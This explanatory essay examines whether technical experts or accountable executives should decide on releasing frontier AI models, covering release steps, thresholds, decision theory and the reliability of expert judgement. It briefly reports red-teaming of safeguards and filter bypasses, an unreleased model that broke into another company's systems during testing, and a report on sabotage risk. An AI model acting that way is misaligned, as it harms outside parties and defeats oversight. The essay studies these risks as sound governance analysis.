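# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is released: technical experts or accountable executives

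## What a release decision is and who takes part

A release decision is a company's choice to make an AI model available outside the company, delay its release, limit who may use it, or withhold it. The decision matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. These programs have learned from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The abilities that make them worth selling can also be used to cause harm. A model that helps a biologist fix a failed experiment may also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief.

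Since 2023, developers have been publishing safety frameworks, which are their rules for testing models for severe risks and for what must be in place before release. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve name conditions under which they would stop a planned release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow such rules. The company that built a model still makes the initial decision about whether to release it, and people disagree about whether that decision should belong to the technical experts who understand the risks or to the executives and directors who answer for the company.

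The harms at issue are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research that speeds up AI development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower threshold that includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

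### The steps of a release

OpenAI's release process is a convenient example because the company's April 2025 framework assigns each step to a particular person or group. Some details may soon change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into another AI company's systems during testing, and a coming model called Astra appeared to be near the highest danger level for cyberattack.

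The work begins with evaluators, the researchers and engineers who measure what a model can do. They run automated tests, and for each test the company sets in advance the score that would suggest the model may have become dangerous. Most models on sale refuse requests for help with weapons, but a determined user may get past the refusals. Evaluators therefore test a version that rarely refuses, using its strongest settings and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

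If the automated scores leave doubt, slower methods follow. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to make the model do harm. Biologists may also run laboratory studies to see whether the model's advice helps people do lab work, and outside organisations may repeat or extend the company's tests. These organisations usually work from outside the company, but in November 2026 OpenAI began to bring some in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

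The company then has to judge from the evidence whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which severe harm becomes markedly more likely. OpenAI has two thresholds. At the "High" level, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and safeguards must be in place even during development. Evaluators put their results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This internal group of OpenAI leaders from several departments reviews risk evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. Test scores alone don't settle the question, because members also have to consider how far they trust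 the tests.

Astra went through this stage in public. In August 2026 OpenAI thought the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and after further evaluations it decided that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to receive the designation. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

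The next question is whether the safeguards are good enough. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse. Others surround it, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and checks on who may have access at all. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could come about, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works, and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Red-teaming is used again here, this time to test the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, pays members of the public who find ways around its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated attacker to match or beat all those participants combined at defeating its filters for chemical and biological weapons.

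Some developers want the whole file to become a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the idea an "aspirational north star" and says the same rigour is hard to achieve for AI models, whose behaviour becomes more complex as they become more capable.

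Safety leads manage the work up to this point. According to a job listing that SiliconANGLE (2025) described, OpenAI's head of preparedness develops threat models (accounts of how harm could occur), runs capability evaluations and sets risk thresholds. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions under which release would be acceptable.

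Someone must now accept or refuse the residual risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names does this and gives the final "go" or "no-go". OpenAI says it does not release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it accepts the risk, it commits to recording why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Anthropic frames acceptance more broadly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks.

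Product leads, the managers responsible for what the company sells, have no separate role in OpenAI's written sequence. They still influence the decision because they usually propose the customers, features, price and launch date that everyone else reviews. An evaluator who asks for another month is therefore asking to delay a planned launch.

The chief executive's approval of a release may not be final. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety decisions. It can call for reports and review the executives' decision, and the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris that the committee could also delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board. Since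 April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

### Degrees of release

A company can give some people access to a model without releasing it to everyone. The company's own staff normally use it first, to write code and do research. This comes before release in the strict sense, but it carries its own risks because the model may work inside systems that the developer relies on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that takes place before staff start using a model.

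Trusted partners often get access next. These may be security firms, laboratories or long-standing customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Developers can widen the group in stages while watching for abuse. They can also give different users different versions of the same service. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that apply to everyone else, so that a vaccine researcher, for instance, can ask questions the filters would otherwise block.

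General paid access opens the model to anyone with a subscription, or to any business that connects its own software to the model. The model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, ban accounts, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. A company can stop before this stage. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

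A developer gives up that control when it releases a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its refusals. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can call for a new review, even if the model is already on sale, and expects its testers to try the retraining that an attacker would try. A later review is also less useful for open weights, because a board that reverses a decision to sell access can have the service switched off within hours but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

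### Who could hold the decision

Companies can divide these steps among the same people in different ways. Under an expert veto, a release cannot go ahead without the experts' consent, but the chief executive may still refuse a release they would allow, for commercial or any other reasons. The strength of the veto depends mainly on which risks it covers and whether anyone can override it.

In an advisory structure, such as the one in OpenAI's written rules, an expert group makes a recommendation and company leadership decides. The experts cannot stop a release themselves. Their influence depends on persuasion and on how awkward it would be for an executive to go against a recorded warning.

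Founder control is a founder's power to decide without effective challenge. It can come from board seats, a majority of shareholder votes, the power to appoint the people meant to check the founder, or the loyalty of staff who would leave with the founder. A company under founder control may still have an advisory group and a board that looks independent. Economists and lawyers distinguish formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Different people can hold the two. A chief executive who always signs what the safety team recommends has formal authority but little real authority. A board whose members owe their seats to the founder may also have little real authority.

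Those who want experts to decide argue that judging a model's danger takes technical knowledge. Whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon is a hard scientific question, and a person who cannot follow the evidence cannot tell a serious warning from a routine caveat. Executives also have reasons to favor reassuring findings, since their revenue, share price and standing against rivals all depend on launching. If they are wrong, the harm may fall on thousands of people who never used the product and had no say in its release. On this view, experts should at least be able to block a release, because leaders who are free to ignore advice are likely to do so when a launch is most valuable and the warning is most needed.

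The opposing view is that release decisions belong with accountable executives, who must explain their decisions and bear the consequences. No test can establish how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. Delay also does harm, because patients wait longer for a useful research tool and defenders go without software that would have found their security flaws. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones press on, the world may end up less safe. On this view, expertise in biology or computer security does not qualify anyone to settle such questions for everybody else. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and courts can hold a company liable, but a safety team with a veto would have power over the whole enterprise without answering for the consequences of its refusals.

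### An invented case

Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to release it to paying customers in two weeks. The developer's framework has a threshold much like the one OpenAI uses for biology. A model crosses this threshold if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The details that follow are imaginary.

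The automated test results are mixed, with scores above the warning level in two areas of biology and below it in three. Eight biologists then question a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Four think its advice would help a beginner get past the mistakes that usually end such attempts. The other four find errors in the same advice that a beginner would not notice. The company also runs a trial in which 40 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Of the 20 who may use the model, 9 succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 who have only a search engine. The difference is 15 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to about 45 points better. The trial is therefore too small to show whether the model helps novices, and a large benefit remains possible.

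The developer has a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Outside testers spent ten days attacking it and found one way through, which engineers have since closed. Nobody knows how many other ways through exist. The filter also blocks some questions from legitimate researchers.

The head of safety wants to treat the threshold as crossed and hold the model back for three months while the company runs a larger trial. OpenAI has taken the first of these steps with its own models when it could not rule out that they had reached a threshold, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. The product lead replies that a rival already sells a model of similar ability with a weaker filter, and that the company would lose its largest customers if it waited three months. One of the evaluators suggests giving the model to a few dozen vetted laboratories in the meantime. The chief executive,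 who is not a biologist, has all three proposals and the two reports. The board's safety committee meets the day before the planned launch.

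## Which parts of the decision are technical

One way to settle the dispute over the hypothetical biology model would be to divide the work. Experts would estimate how likely the model is to cause harm, and executives would decide how much risk a given benefit justifies. Environmental regulators have long described their own work this way, with scientists doing "risk assessment" and officials doing "risk management". If the division works, it would resolve much of the disagreement over who should decide, because experts would have the last word on the facts and executives on everything else.

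### A rule for release

Decision theory gives the division an exact form. Let B be the benefit of release if all goes well, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability of harm. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL, which is the benefit weighted by its probability minus the loss weighted by its probability. Withholding the model counts as zero. Release is therefore the better choice only when (1 − p)B exceeds pL, and this rearranges to

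p < B / (B + L)

Experts supply p, executives supply B and L, and the rest is arithmetic.

Suppose that releasing the biology model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and that a successful attack with its help would do $1 trillion of damage (equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million each). The limit is then 1/1,001, so the company should release the model only if it puts the risk of such an attack below about 0.1 per cent. An executive who puts the damage at $100 billion gets a limit of 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

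Suppose the developer's experts give estimates of p ranging from 0.05 per cent to 2 per cent. The table shows the expected value of release at both ends of that range and at one point between them.

| Probability of harm | If the loss is $1 trillion | If the loss is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | gain of $0.5 billion | gain of $0.95 billion |
| 0.5% | loss of $4 billion | gain of $0.5 billion |
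| 2% | loss of $19 billion | loss of $1 billion |

The most optimistic expert's estimate supports release whichever loss the executives choose, and the most pessimistic expert's supports withholding. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the answer depends on how bad the executives think the harm would be. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of the two extremes is 1.03 per cent, just above the 1 per cent limit for the smaller loss. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is 0.32 per cent, well below that limit. If the executives choose the smaller loss, the analyst's choice of average could therefore decide whether the model goes on sale.

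Estimating B and L takes technical knowledge as well as value judgments. Epidemiologists should estimate how many people an attack would kill, and values come in only when deciding how much weight to put on each death. L also depends on whose losses the company counts. A developer worth $100 billion cannot itself lose more than that, so an executive who considered only the company's losses would accept a risk of 1 per cent. The public, which stands to lose $1 trillion, would accept only 0.1 per cent.

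The rule also compares only two options. Releasing the model to a few dozen vetted laboratories, as one evaluator in the invented case suggested, would lower both B and p and would need its own calculation. The rival's model complicates p, because p should count only the risk that a release adds to a world where people can already buy something similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers now reason in terms of this added, or "marginal", risk, but do so inconsistently. The result depends on which baseline someone chooses.

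### Inductive risk

The division also assumes that experts can arrive at p without making value judgements. Philosophers have argued over that assumption for seventy years in debates about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a factual claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner added that it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

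The judgement is easy to see in a statistical test, because whoever runs one has to choose how often to tolerate a false alarm. In the invented laboratory trial, 9 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 20 without it. From these results, a tester who tolerates one false alarm in twenty, the usual convention, would not report that the model helps, but one who tolerates one in three would. The stricter standard also misses more real dangers. If the model truly doubled novices' success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the effect about half the time under the strict standard and about one time in ten under the loose one. A larger trial would reduce both kinds of error, but it would take three months. Until then, the tester can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other, and so has to judge whether a needless delay is worse than an undetected danger.

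Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. Given the same probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, a doctor might refuse to inject a child while a vet injects a monkey. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them. Jeffrey had each user multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the larger total. The release rule uses the same calculation. In one of Jeffrey's examples, the prize is so large that it is worth trying for even with a 0.001 chance of success. In the biology case, the possible loss is so large that a 0.001 chance of harm is enough to rule out release.

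Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 per cent accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.1 per cent, and so has still decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not accept other hypotheses and need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest objections to his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

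Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians often saw no reasonable grounds for assigning a probability to a hypothesis. For these cases, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, the developer could never release the biology model while any chance of an attack remained. Jeffrey thought the rule was too pessimistic for general use but right in some conditions, though he had no account of which ones. A company that picks one rule over the other has judged how cautious to be before anyone has made any estimates.

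In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that before scientists have a probability to report, they have already chosen methods, sorted ambiguous data and adopted assumptions for interpreting them, and that a mistake in any of these can hurt people. Douglas's main case was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 rat study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists re-examined the study's slides of female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading produced a different count of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading could not agree, so they voted and treated four votes as a consensus. Their lower estimate led Maine to relax its rules.

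A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer protects the public but causes some needless regulation, while one who counts none avoids that regulation but leaves the public less protected. Researchers often guard against this bias by hiding which animals received the chemical. They could not hide this completely here, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

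Evaluators of AI models face borderline cases as well. Someone has to grade the biology model's answers, and some are partly right. If the graders count doubtful answers as failures, the experts who read the results will tend to estimate a lower p, and the chief executive will see that estimate but not the doubtful answers. Douglas's objection to Jeffrey rests on the point that decision-makers cannot weigh a risk that scientists took on their behalf and never reported.

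*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) grants that the argument is convincing if scientists must give policy makers plain answers, but denies that they must. They can instead report ranges, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, state their conclusions in conditional form, or report that they know very little. A suitably cautious statement can be as certain as the fact that coal burns, so the scientist has no practical risk of error to weigh. Betz takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and matches each with the kind of statement it can support. Betz's motive is democratic, since he holds that elected institutions should set a society's goals rather than a handful of experts.

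Douglas had already objected, in a 2009 book that Betz quotes, that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that treating the error as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until the remaining doubt no longer matters. This is possible, but it makes the statement less useful. The developer's evaluators could safely report that p lies between 0 and 10 per cent, and the chief executive would learn almost nothing. A narrower range would be more helpful but more likely to be wrong, and how far to narrow it depends partly on how much harm an error would do. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and this looks like one of them.

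Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but repairs it and concludes that scientific advisers cannot avoid value judgements in practice. Most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, according to the philosopher Matthew Brown, though the matter is not completely settled. Betz's advice is still useful to a company, because if evaluators show the results under both ways of grading doubtful answers, the report's readers can make a choice that the graders would otherwise make for them.

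### Questions that science cannot answer

Some quantities that matter to a release decision may be impossible to measure with any feasible experiment. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. One example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to test directly, at 95 per cent confidence, whether 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5 per cent. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, and got figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year, but they could not prove that they had considered every way a reactor might fail or check the figure by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

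One such question is how likely a model's release is to lead to a mass-casualty attack. Even if every release carried the same risk, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 0.1 per cent per release. A letter in reply to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. For the invented developer, a larger trial could establish within three months whether the model helps novices with laboratory work, but no trial could establish how many people would then attempt an attack and succeed.

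In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) had difficulty converting companies' danger thresholds into numbers. They multiply the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a success does, then compare the totals with and without AI. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. For cyberattack, they produced a calculation, but they based it on illustrative attack volumes and success rates that they assumed themselves, and they do not offer it as a way to decide on releases. Even existing harm is hard to measure. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2024, while the worldwide estimate that Anterola and colleagues use is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes spending on defence and excludes stolen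 intellectual property.

Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say where science ends, and that those defending a position found this hard. For questions beyond science, he favoured formal hearings in which opposing experts argue before a body with the power to decide. Engineers could also reduce a disputed risk. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original standards allowed, which eased much of the dispute over those standards. Likewise, a developer that cannot establish p could restrict access or strengthen its filters until even the most pessimistic expert's estimate fell below the limit. In the invented case, with a possible loss of $1 trillion, the risk would have to fall to about a twentieth of its original level.

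### What the wording of thresholds leaves to experts

Developers' safety frameworks rarely state an acceptable p. They rely mostly on capability thresholds, which stand in for risk without specifying how likely or how severe the harm would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes an alternative, the risk threshold, which limits how much estimated risk is acceptable. B/(B + L) is one such limit. If a company's leaders have not set a risk threshold, the people who apply its capability thresholds have to choose their own.

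OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is an example. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, but the framework gives no probability that would count as sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the standard for safeguards against misuse repeats the phrase and leaves the necessary level of assurance very unclear. Members of the group who find the safeguards sufficient have therefore decided how much residual risk is tolerable, which the simple division leaves to executives. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible", so even before the chief executive sees them, its members have to consider how disruptive a delay would be.

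The biology threshold leaves a similar gap because it depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. A trial can show a gain of 15 percentage points without showing whether that gain is meaningful. Companies may also be judging different things. Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a single model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

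The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra in August, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent. Had OpenAI required proof of Critical capability first, the paused work could have continued until the evaluations were complete. OpenAI had already taken the same approach to the lower threshold, High. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

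Nobody can literally rule out anything about an untested system, so experts who use the phrase must have in mind some probability that they would ignore. A version of the release rule shows what that probability should depend on. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of precautions that turn out to be needless, and D the net harm that the precautions prevent if it has. Precautions are worth taking when q is above C/(C + D). If a three-month delay costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, the experts should treat the threshold as crossed once q passes 1 per cent. If the delay costs $500 million, they should wait until q passes 9 per cent. An expert who puts q at 3 per cent therefore cannot tell whether to raise the alarm without knowing what a delay would cost, which the product lead knows. *Intolerable Risk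 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgement and doesn't specify how far to err.

### How far the division holds

Some questions are clearly technical, such as whether a model can break into a particular test network. People who disagree about everything else can run that test again. Others are clearly not technical, such as how much a death should count against faster medical research. Many of the judgements that settle a close case fall in between, including how to grade a doubtful answer, how to combine conflicting estimates and when to stop testing. A chief executive without technical training may not know that anyone has made these choices, and an evaluator who makes them alone may be setting the company's tolerance for risk without the authority to do so.

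Separating risk assessment from risk management also does not stop executives from choosing which account of the facts to accept. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the separation a façade and notes that interested parties with enough resources can nearly always find a credentialed expert to support their preferred reading. Estimates of p run from 0.05 to 2 per cent, so a chief executive who wants to launch the biology model need only believe the most optimistic expert. Neither experts nor executives can therefore claim the whole decision by calling it purely technical or purely a matter of values.

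A company can still separate the two kinds of judgement more clearly than the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages to suit different goals. At the invented developer, the executives would put figures on the loss from an attack and the cost of a delay, and decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a real danger. The evaluators would then report which of the three proposals each set of figures supported, and where a different reading of the data would change the answer. The executives would have to commit to their figures before the results came in, because otherwise they could choose figures that allowed the launch.

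## The case for experts deciding, and how reliable their judgement is

The case for expert authority starts from the need for someone to judge the evidence, even if executives commit to their figures in advance. The moderate version calls for an expert veto over severe risks, or at least a rule that experts must assess a model before its release. Almost all specialists accept the second demand. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits. This doesn't amount to support for a veto, because a chief executive can read an audit and launch anyway.

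The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals at work. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he spent much of his career looking for ways to promote reliance on expert intuition when executives make decisions. His examples of expert judgement come from outside AI, but they show what a company might lose if its experts could only advise.

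### Arguments for expert authority

An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model has seen borderline answers and near misses that a summary leaves out. Some of what the evaluator has learned may be hard to put in writing. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. When researchers asked the nurses about particular cases, they found a range of cues the nurses had relied on, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. If an AI evaluator has a similar sense that a model is dangerous, a chief executive who insists on written proof will not hear about it.

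People without skill also have strong hunches, and these feel no different to them than an expert's hunches feel to the expert. A chief executive therefore cannot tell from an evaluator's confidence whether the evaluator's worry comes from skill. First-hand knowledge is also narrow. The evaluator knows how the model behaved in tests but may know little about what rivals sell or what a delay would cost.

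Experts also have less to gain from a launch than executives do, and an evaluator's reputation depends partly on finding problems that others missed. This difference shrinks when the experts work for the developer. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, and an evaluator with $2 million of stock would lose $100,000 if a delay cut the share price by 5 per cent. The safety team is also supposed to check the executives, but the executives hire its members, set its budget and can disband it.

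Outside review is one remedy when experts are assessing their own employer's models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the sabotage risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published with it an internal review and an independent one by METR, whose reviewers were the only assessors not employed by Anthropic.

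Experts can also be too cautious. If a model they approved contributes to an attack, investigators will ask who approved it. But nobody will be able to name the patients who waited longer for a treatment because the experts held back a harmless model.

Supporters of a veto also point out that a wrong release may be irreversible. A company that delays a safe model can release it later, but it cannot recall open weights or make a user forget a working method for growing a pathogen. This difference is a good reason to let the people most likely to notice a danger stop a release. But delay can also do permanent harm, and the argument is weaker for a model that the developer can still withdraw. The argument also supports caution rather than expert control in particular, since a cautious chief executive could hold back a risky model too.

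Giving experts a veto can reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous model even if they are no better judges than the executives. Suppose each group would approve a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both to consent cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 30 to 9 per cent, but raises the chance of holding back a safe one from 10 to 19 per cent. The veto's value depends on the experts' independence as well as their skill, because it changes nothing if they approve whatever they expect the executives to want.

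### How often experts agree

If experts disagree, the outcome of a veto depends on which of them the company hired. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among experts in research planning rather than in release decisions. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

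Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. After discussion, they agreed 49 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for the post-discussion judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate agreement at 77 per cent on the resulting 92 pairs. The estimate is 83 per cent for pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 meet that condition.

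Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 per cent, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but the other two kinds of disagreement would also arise in a dispute over a release.

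Ten researchers are a small sample, and some rated proposals outside their speciality. Whether a research project is promising is also a less clearly defined question than whether a filter stops a known attack, so experts may agree more often about the evidence for a release decision. Even so, one expert's judgement looks like a weak basis for a veto. A company would learn more by asking several experts to record their views separately before discussing them.

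### Experts as forecasters

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Forecasts are a better test of accuracy because people can later compare them with events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting events), and they deliberated in four stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

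The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but the AI experts' and superforecasters' final forecasts still differed widely. According to the tournament's 2023 report, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the experts' knowledge gave them no clear advantage. The result doesn't support the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk either, because events up to 2025 can't settle a forecast about 2100. Specialists also don't all take the same side on AI risk. The institute's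 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it, and two of the sceptics were subject experts.

People closer to the technology have predicted AI progress more accurately than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the experts' errors were large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million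 reward. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable account of a survey about a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. An error of that size matters for release decisions because a company that expects slow progress in hacking may not have safeguards ready when a dangerous model arrives.

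In Todd's results, company leaders predicted the pace of progress better than most specialists did, which is a point in executives' favour. But a chief executive who predicts rapid progress is also promoting the company, and someone who can predict how capable the next model will be may not be able to predict how much harm it will do.

### A precaution and a trial

Anthropic had to make a judgement about harm when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company ranks its protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL, and all its earlier models had run under ASL-2. That level includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarding against opportunistic theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 calls for stronger protection against misuse and theft, enough to resist sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explains in *Activating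 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started preparing these measures before any model required them.

Safety evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an online critique drawing on a *Time* report. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed the stricter ASL-3 standard. Its rules required that standard anyway for any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

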